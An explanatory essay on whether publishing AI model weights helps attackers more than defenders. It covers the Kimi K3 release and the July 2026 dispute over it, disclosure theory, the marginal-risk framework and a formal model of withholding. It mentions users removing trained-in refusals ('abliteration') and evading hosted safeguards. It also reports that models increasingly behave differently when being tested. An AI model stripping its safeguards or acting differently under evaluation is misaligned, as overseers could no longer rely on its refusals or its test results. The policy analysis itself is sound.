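# When distributing AI models and data helps attackers more than defenders

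## What is distributed, and what the dispute is about

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, code or predictions. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models.

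Many of the skills that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to an engineer who wants to repair them and a thief who wants to break in. Publishing the model gives it to both, and the dispute is over which of them gains more. Pathogen researchers and computer security researchers argued about this kind of publication long before AI. The argument over AI became openly political in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave away a model that came close to the best American ones.

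### What a developer can hand over

Weights give their holder the most freedom. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), people who run a model on their own hardware can keep sensitive data private, use a version that never changes without notice, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) without restriction. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training, so a small group can reshape a model that it could not have built.

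Training data is the material a model learned from. Anyone who has it can examine it, add or remove material and, with enough computing power, train a different model. One dataset can therefore stay in use longer than many models. The Pile, a public text collection of 1,346 gigabytes, contributed to many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. Some data is hazardous even if no model is trained on it, and Solaiman and colleagues advise storing and sharing sensitive collections securely.

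Code is the set of programs that train and run a model. It is of little use without the software libraries it depends on, and if the developer keeps those private, neither honest nor malicious researchers can reproduce the work.

Research findings travel most easily, since a reader can carry off a method without downloading anything, but they demand the most from the person who receives them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, recalls that he objected to OpenAI's plan of 2016 to do its work in the open because he expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could simply leak. Anyone with the algorithm would then have had a leading laboratory of their own. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, and he now thinks that people with open weights can use a model but not improve upon it. (That holds for improvement on a leading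 laboratory's scale. Fine-tuning is within reach of far smaller groups.)

With hosted access, the provider hands over none of this. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can check who the users are, limit how much they ask, refuse particular requests and close accounts. But this makes users dependent on the provider. Solaiman and colleagues note that a hosted model can change without warning, and that the provider may see confidential material its customers type in.

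Developers combine these elements in different ways, so releases range from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, a company uses a model only internally. In order of increasing openness, it may instead give a few vetted users access under conditions (managed access), sell access to the public, or let customers fine-tune a model that it still hosts. Publishing the weights is a larger step than any of these, and a developer can do so while keeping the training data private. A release is fully open only if the developer publishes the weights, code, data and documentation together. "Open weight" and "open source" therefore mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably.

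### Why published weights stay published

Neither side disputes that publishing weights is irreversible. Weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original without any connection to the developer. If the developer deletes the file from the download site, the copies remain. When someone runs a copy on private hardware, the developer receives no requests, so it has no log to search for misuse and no account to close. A developer who discovers a fault, such as a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's machine, so people who want to exploit the fault can keep using the old file.

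People who download a model can also avoid its safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or let a provider block them. A provider's filters run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of its weights, which the holder can change. Users call removing these refusals "abliteration". CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The same report contrasts this with the closed Claude models made by Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic found that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. Moonshot could do that for customers of its own service,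 but not for someone with a downloaded copy.

### Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and few can run

Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and opened hosted access the same day. It published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and consistently outperformed the others in the comparison.

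K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. The network contains 896 specialised parts, or "experts", and sends each fragment of text through 16 of them, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This saves more calculation than memory, because the next fragment may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. The download is therefore large, at 1.56 terabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

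Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI. This is for efficiency, and K3 can run on fewer. The team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, had K3 working on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips on publication day. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes this as a tight fit and gives a minimum of sixteen chips for the B200, which has less memory. It recommends several machines for heavy traffic. Even the small installation is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the eight chips they recommended for DeepSeek v3, an earlier open-weight model, would cost $256,000, not including the server.

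A downloadable model is therefore not necessarily usable, and Solaiman and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They call a component available once a developer releases it, and accessible only to people who have the hardware, skill and money to use it. Renting makes K3 accessible to more people. On the day of publication Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (text fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. A customer who rents needs no accelerators, but again sends requests to a company that could log or refuse them. Only people who run the model themselves can avoid being watched, and for a model this size they need either money or somebody else's machines.

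Developers can lower that barrier by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues point to distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model that run on a personal computer, with some loss of performance. Better software can also lower the barrier. Moonshot had published a fast implementation of one of K3's components. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, reworked it for the older H100 chip, and the vLLM team tested his improvements on newer chips and adopted them within a day. Moonshot did not have to arrange this work, which is much of the appeal of open release, but it also could not choose who would benefit.

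Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. This clause restrains firms that a court can reach but does little to stop a criminal group. By November 2026 there was a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3 but had additional training. *JFinBench* (2026) reports that it scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on a test drawn from Japanese financial certification exams. The newer version does not affect copies of the original K3, which all still work as they did in July.

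### Three terms and three groups

The offence–defence balance describes how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with preventing it or limiting its harm. It differs between fields, so the same model could favour defenders in computer security and attackers in biology. It can also shift as technology changes.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. A very dangerous model may add little risk if an equally dangerous one is already in circulation. K3 was well behind the leading closed models in a British test of its cyber capabilities, but its marginal risk depends on whether it was better than what attackers could already download. Even a mediocre model may add a good deal of risk if it is the first of its kind that nobody can switch off.

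Proliferation control limits who can obtain a dangerous technology, its ingredients or the knowledge to use it. For AI, it includes withholding model weights and restricting sales of advanced chips. Chip restrictions can slow the training of a model regardless of what its developer later publishes.

"Attackers" and "defenders" are also too broad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical paper on release decisions, distinguishes sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic misuse, and both from defenders. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services and rich criminal organisations, can buy accelerators, hire engineers, steal weights or train their own model. If a developer withholds one model, they look for a substitute, meaning another source of an adequate version of the same capability. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get, and a refusal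 or a large hardware bill may be enough to put them off. Dispersed defenders are the many hospitals, water companies, small businesses and volunteer programmers who each have to protect their own systems, most of them alongside other work.

A restriction affects these groups unequally. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model gives those adversaries a relative advantage, even while it keeps the model from opportunists. The paper concludes that the safety value of withholding depends on whose access it delays and what harm or protection the delay prevents. Much of the public argument depends on which of these groups each speaker has in mind.

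### The dispute of July 2026

K3's debut triggered an industry campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were also reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed an open letter on 24 July urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft (2026).

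Much of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and less dependence on a single supplier. On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also argue that if many teams have the model, more of them can find and fix weaknesses, as happened with open-source software. They add that being closed does not make a model safe, because intruders can breach it, it can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and reliance on a few providers means that a failure at one would affect everyone.

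Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights appeared. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry more of this risk than closed ones, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers. He asks instead for tighter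 controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite "at least as likely". In his example, from biology, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would have to develop, make and distribute countermeasures, which took an enormous effort even under Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020. He estimates that such a defence would take several years at best. The signatories use the example of cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it, and do not discuss biology.

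Both texts reject a ban, accept that release is irreversible, and call for testing. They differ on what should happen before the results are in. The signatories want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that early restrictions would drive innovation abroad. Amodei wants developers to test first, and he concedes that this works only if China takes part. In August the investor David Sacks objected that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which he said would not accept the same constraints. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Amodei's July statement is narrower, since it would base the decision about each model on its test results.

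Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business. However, commercial interests do not always predict who signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Google and OpenAI signed although they also depend on closed models.

Some people decline to take either side for now. They face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Alexander, writing in August, chose to wait. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run because he expects the models to become dangerous, but he opposes spending political effort on a pre-emptive ban. Governments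 dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so he expects a damaging wave of AI-assisted hacking to bring restrictions long before it brings collapse. He also values openness because it offers AI that belongs to its user and not to a company that can change the terms.

He extends the argument to bioterrorism with less confidence. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median non-state incident listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects the first small success to alarm governments into acting. He considers the strongest objection to be that attempts are so rare, and AI advances so quickly, that there may be no small attack to give warning before a large one.

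## Theory: when publication helps defenders more than attackers

The signatories of the July letter argued from software flaws, and Amodei argued from viruses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why these examples support opposite conclusions. The paper applies the offence–defence balance, a concept from the study of war, to a piece of knowledge, and asks whether publishing it does more for people who want to cause harm or for people who want to prevent it. The answer covers only security. Open science has other benefits, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, and these could justify a publication that makes misuse somewhat easier.

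### What publication gives each side

Suppose a researcher publishes a description of a flaw in a widely used program, and a laboratory publishes a method for making a virus more dangerous.

The harm from either publication depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Programs contain many flaws, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so criminals may already know about this one. Perhaps only a few specialist laboratories could develop the virus method, in which case publishing it gives attackers something they could not otherwise have had. Defenders likewise gain little from an insight they already had or a warning about an obvious danger.

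Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Using ready-made attack code for a software flaw may take almost no skill, but using a method for working with viruses takes equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. Only experiments can show how much of that knowledge an AI model supplies. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the author releases. A new scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had nearly reached it. Code matters more to less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

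Disclosure can also recruit defenders. The more people and organisations start looking for a fix, the stronger the case for publishing. When a software flaw is disclosed, the vendor can assign its own engineers to it, and outsiders can help. Publishing information about a dangerous virus might similarly attract vaccine researchers. But recruits are useful only if a solution exists and the published knowledge helps them find it. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

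Software vendors can often patch a flaw completely within weeks, but some viruses have resisted decades of work. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine, although they accept that publication could make sense where researchers can develop a treatment in reasonable time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even with a very capable model for predicting protein structures, defenders may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

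Finally, a fix has to reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it for all its visitors at once, and much downloaded software updates itself. A vaccine, as Amodei pointed out, is slow to make and distribute, and people also have to agree to take it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case between these two. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom of computer security, where repairs are much cheaper than replacing locks.

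The more damage an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders. A small advantage for attackers matters more for a pandemic virus than for an obscure website.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws, but a patch protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows network file sharing and written EternalBlue, a program that used the flaw to break into computers. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers and encrypted each victim's files for ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

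The patch was eight weeks old by then. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm had disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The health service's computing body had sent warnings in March and April. Some people still had not updated after WannaCry, and in June another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same exploit.

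The delay had causes besides carelessness, since an organisation that installs an update may have to interrupt its work and check that older equipment still runs. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game in which each user weighs the burden of installing an update against the protection it offers, and some reasonably decline. The paper treats releasing an update as a form of disclosure, because an attacker can learn from it where the flaw was. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. A hacker learns little from the update if they would soon have found the flaw anyway, but if they would never have found it, the update gives them a way into every machine whose owner has not yet installed it.

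WannaCry's creators were also in the Goldilocks zone, since they were skilled enough to build a worm around EternalBlue but relied on somebody else's exploit to do it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

### How long to wait before disclosing

Security researchers commonly handle this problem by telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing it after a protected period, so that the vendor has time to prepare a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long this period should be. A social planner, representing a public-interest body that handles reports of flaws, sets the deadline and tries to minimise the total cost to society. The vendor then decides when to release its patch.

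A vendor saves money by working more slowly on a patch, and its customers suffer much of the damage from any attack in the meantime. Without outside pressure, it therefore tends to deliver the patch later than would be best for society. The planner can hurry the vendor by shortening the protected period, because customers will be angry if the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready. But if the period ends without a patch, attackers learn of a flaw that users cannot yet repair. The best protected period balances the damage from a slow vendor against the damage from early disclosure, and in some cases the vendor responds by releasing the patch on the day the period ends.

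Arora, Telang and Xu also test the objection that haste produces bad patches, and find that a longer period does not always result in a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. The planner can then set an earlier deadline, but the total cost can rise because the users who can protect themselves leave the others worse off.

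The protected period works because it gives a particular company, the vendor, time to remove the danger. A developer can easily delay the release of an AI model, but there may be no equivalent of the vendor to make use of the delay.

### Why AI is harder to patch

OpenAI copied the practice in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It then released the model in stages, which it described as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual month or so for software flaws. A team at the University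 of Washington published Grover, a generator of fake news articles, arguing that people need to study an attack to prepare for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe find these arguments sensible for software but doubt they apply to AI. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. Researchers could warn the public to trust less of what it reads and hears, but people might then distrust true information too.

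Defenders might instead use AI to detect AI-generated content. Grover was good at recognising its own articles, but after the ones it caught were filtered out, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. In the telephone case, even an accurate detector would have to listen in on private calls, and it would sometimes mistake a real person for a machine.

Counterfactual possession can also favour attackers. Some governments that spread disinformation may employ researchers who could build a text generator unaided, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue for counting all the likely wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power. The defenders are often large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably have made the discovery themselves. In such cases, publication helps attackers more. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively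 conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They were writing about the fakes of 2019. When a model's dangerous skill is finding flaws in software, vendors can patch the weaknesses it exposes, so the same factors favour publication more than their general conclusion suggests. But a vendor can learn from a report on a flaw exactly what to repair, whereas a published model gives everyone a better way to search. Defenders have to search before they can repair anything, so the outcome depends on how thoroughly each side searches.

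### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

They illustrate the idea with a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can march through the gap, so a whole wall is worth far more than twice as much. Similarly, a small army cannot guard every point, so the attacker gathers its forces where the line is thin. As both armies grow, the attacker can at first break through with larger forces. Eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere, and because only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place, the attacker can no longer gain a large enough local advantage.

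The same reasoning applies to zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the efforts of the attacker and the defender, in units that each yield one discovery on average. If the two search independently, the attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed each of them with probability (N − D)/N. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

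A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither effort exceeds N. For a system with ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker's effort | Zero-days if the defender's effort is equal | Zero-days if the defender's effort stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

When attackers and defenders both search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives attackers more flaws to exploit. The number of zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't, peaks when each side can find half the flaws. Beyond that point, defenders have already found most of the flaws that attackers find, and when both sides search at full effort, no flaws are left to exploit.

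A better tool for finding flaws increases the efforts of both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on where the two sides start. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automation could favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, but only if defenders eventually find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They add that automated tools could help defenders sooner, because the tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. The more the discoveries overlap, the fewer zero-days remain. An open-weight model that both sides use could increase the overlap further if defenders search their own systems with it as diligently as attackers do.

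Many will not, as the right-hand column of the table illustrates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the favourable long-run result matters only if organisations invest in defence. Leading technology companies can be expected to do so, but organisations that lag behind in technology may not. The formula is also generous to defenders because it treats everyone who wants a flaw repaired as a single defender and counts the flaw as harmless once any of them has found it. It would therefore count EternalBlue as harmless from March 2017, two months before WannaCry used it to spread.

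Other models differ on what happens as defences grow. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI. The second effect is zero if the defender has no AI and grows with every unit the defender adds. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink as it invests more, roughly the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's sequence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) is more encouraging. Its profit-seeking attacker matches the defender's spending for a while, cuts back once the returns no longer justify the cost, and gives up if the defender spends enough. Such spending might deter a ransomware gang, but it offers less protection from an intelligence service that is not trying to make money.

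Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough for growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. Full defence of any one point must stop an attack there; the defender must be able, with enough investment, to defend every point fully; at lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap; and the success of the whole attack must depend on success at one or more points. They think missile defence fails the second condition, because interceptors can miss or get in each other's way however many the defender deploys. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, an average of one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

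They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest reasons for pessimism. To defend one point fully, a country would need an effective countermeasure that has reached nearly everyone, and to defend every point, it would need one for each virus an attacker might choose. General measures such as cleaner indoor air could protect against many viruses, but they take years to install. More investment may still favour defenders eventually, though the dangerous period before then could be long.

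Because the result depends so heavily on starting points, knowing which side generally has the advantage is of limited use. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things, including the incentive to attack, the damage an attack does and the difficulty of carrying one out. It argues that the practical aim is to shift the balance towards defence, whichever side is ahead. Likewise, a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how much that release would shift the balance.

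### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turn that question into a procedure. ("Open foundation models" is their term for large, general-purpose open-weight models.) Their six steps apply to one kind of misuse at a time. They work through the example of using a model to find software flaws automatically:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
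2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks.
3. Establish the defences that exist without open models. Defenders can run the same tools, protect systems in several layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
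5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Language models can improve fuzzers, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance.

They judged the marginal risk to be low, but following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had long made such pictures possible, but people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and others could then use it with little skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Social media platforms could take down the pictures, though not from private or encrypted channels. No one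 can recall the weights in either case, and the risks differ because of the tools and defences that already existed.

It also matters whether a developer compares open release with the world as it is or with selling hosted access to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, since users can get around a provider's safeguards. A provider may also struggle to recognise misuse, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an engineer or a thief.

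When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. This did not make those six wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. By 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess open models. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because other people may fine-tune the model later and because models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. It recommends naming in advance the changes that should trigger a new evaluation.

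The low estimate for automated flaw-finding can become outdated because it described the models of early 2024. The sixth step lists the assumptions that later evidence could overturn.

### When small increments add up

Releases that each pass a marginal-risk test can together create a danger that nobody would have accepted at the outset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection to the approach its predecessor endorsed. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the chance of a successful attack by no more than five per cent of its current level. Fifteen such releases could more than double the chance. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, because each measures from a baseline that earlier releases have raised.

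A defender of the framework can reply that the moving baseline causes this problem. Kapoor and colleagues ask in their second and third steps about risks and defences in the absence of open models. On that reading, an analyst would count the contribution of all fifteen releases, rather than measure the fifteenth against a baseline that includes the other fourteen. The 2026 report uses a different baseline, which includes all existing models, open ones among them. Leaving open models out of the baseline does not entirely solve the problem, because closed models improve too. If each new open model is compared with the latest closed one, the level of danger considered acceptable still rises.

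The defender can add that not every increment has to raise the risk. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step includes the defences that people build in response, some of them with the help of open models. If software vendors repair flaws faster than new models help attackers exploit them, the total risk falls, even though each release seemed to add a little at the time. This reply is much weaker for pathogens, because several models could come out in the time it takes to develop and distribute one vaccine, and the risks would accumulate in the meantime.

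Kapoor and colleagues also did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding what to release. They say that it does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot account for unforeseen dangers and does not get the companies involved to coordinate. An overall limit on risk would have to come from elsewhere, such as a government. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it does little to help a policymaker who has been using marginal risk as the only test.

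The hardest part of the disagreement is about responsibility. If an equally capable model is already available, a developer who withholds its own prevents very little harm and gives up the benefits of publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe had rejected this kind of reasoning in 2020. They thought researchers should disregard how likely others are to publish the same thing and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also advised judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, because critics had dismissed GPT-2 as too hard to steer for propaganda, a limitation that later models soon began to remove.

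Their rule prevents risk from slowly accumulating if most developers follow it. If most do not, a developer who withholds a model gives up the benefits of release while attackers use a competitor's model. The marginal-risk test describes that developer's situation more accurately, but developers as a group cannot use it to decide when to stop releasing models.

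## A formal model of withholding, early access and open release

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 preprint by Daniel Commey, works out mathematically when withholding a model delays attackers more than defenders. Its numerical values are illustrative, so a developer cannot use it to decide what to do with a real model, but it identifies what the developer would need to know.

### Four policies

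The laboratory in the model has already trained an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. It can choose among four policies:

- Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and offers hosted or vetted use.
- Under a defender-first window, it gives the model to selected defenders at once and publishes the weights after a time τ.
- Under safeguarded open weights, it publishes immediately, with default refusals that a skilled user can remove.
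- Under minimally restricted open weights, it publishes immediately with few such defaults.

While the laboratory controls access, sophisticated adversaries and dispersed defenders each look for a substitute. The adversaries have more ways to get one, including distilling a hosted model or buying access through an intermediary. Opportunistic attackers do not search in the formal model, which treats them as a source of continuing harm that grows when access becomes easy.

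Commey gives each searching group an acquisition rate, λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. A rate of 0.95 per year means an adversary still without a substitute has roughly an 8 per cent chance of finding one in the next month. That chance stays the same however long the search has lasted, and the average wait is 1/λ. In the paper's baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

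### Who waits longer

The paper compares the two groups by adding up the time each spends with a substitute, discounting later years at a rate ρ. At the baseline value of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today.

If a group obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it, its discounted access is the integral of e^(−ρt) from T onwards, which is e^(−ρT)/ρ. T is uncertain, so the next step is to average over all the possible waits. For a wait with a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The expected discounted access, A, is therefore

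A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Under withholding, the adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years, and the defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Immediate publication would give each group 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore reduces the adversaries' total by about 0.77 and the defenders' by about 0.95, which slightly favours the adversaries. Commey calls this access inversion, and it happens whenever λS is greater than λD, whatever the discount rate.

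The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on which rate is higher, and the paper does not measure either. The paper also counts only access, although a year with the AI model may be worth far more to one group than to the other.

A second formula takes usefulness into account. Let H be the period a policymaker cares about, and let q be the capability the model adds to a group that has it. By time H, a group has failed to find a substitute with probability e^(−λH), and only in that case does release give it something new. The expected gain from release is therefore

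q × e^(−λH).

The baseline sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Over one year, adversaries gain about 0.43 from release and defenders about 0.47. The released model is more useful for attack, but defenders gain slightly more because they are slower to find a substitute on their own. Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding one themselves, so they gain nearly the full value of q.

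Different rates reverse the result. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), but λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5. Without release, adversaries would wait five years on average and defenders eight months. Over one year, release adds 0.819 to the adversaries and 0.223 to the defenders, a ratio of about 3.7. This is the traditional case for withholding, and it resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about fake text.

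Adversaries can also gain more than defenders from release, even when they find substitutes faster. If λS is 2 and λD is 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries gain 0.677 from release and defenders gain 0.607. The argument for openness on the grounds that criminals will get the technology anyway therefore depends on both how soon they will get it and how much more they could do with it than defenders could.

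### The point at which release beats control

To rank the policies, Commey adds the other costs and benefits of release. These are the remaining quantities and their baseline values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| n | Defensive reach: how widely defenders take part | 0.18 under control, 0.48 in a defender-first window, 1.00 with open weights |
| η | Extra protection from each unit of reach | 0.55 |
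| m | Continuing harm from opportunistic misuse | 0.62 with no safeguards, 4 per cent of that under control |
| δ | Share of that misuse that default safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| f | Share of defensive value lost when safeguards obstruct legitimate work | 0.13 |
| b | Other continuing benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 under control, 0.17 in the window, 0.34 with safeguarded weights, 0.40 with minimally restricted weights |
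| I | One-time expected loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0 under control, 0.38 with safeguarded weights, 0.52 with minimally restricted weights |

In the simplest version of the model, each unit of adversary capability adds a fixed amount of harm, α, and each unit of defender capability prevents a fixed amount, β.

The result is easiest to follow if G stands for everything that release changes apart from the sophisticated adversaries' access. G adds the gains in defence and other benefits, then subtracts the extra opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss. Release beats control when

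G > α × qS / (λS + ρ),

where qS is the adversaries' value of q. The right-hand side is the harm that sophisticated adversaries do because release gives them the model sooner than they would otherwise have had it. The faster they find substitutes, the smaller this harm becomes. There can therefore be a threshold value of λS, above which release is better and below which control is better. Rearranging the inequality puts it at α × qS / G − ρ.

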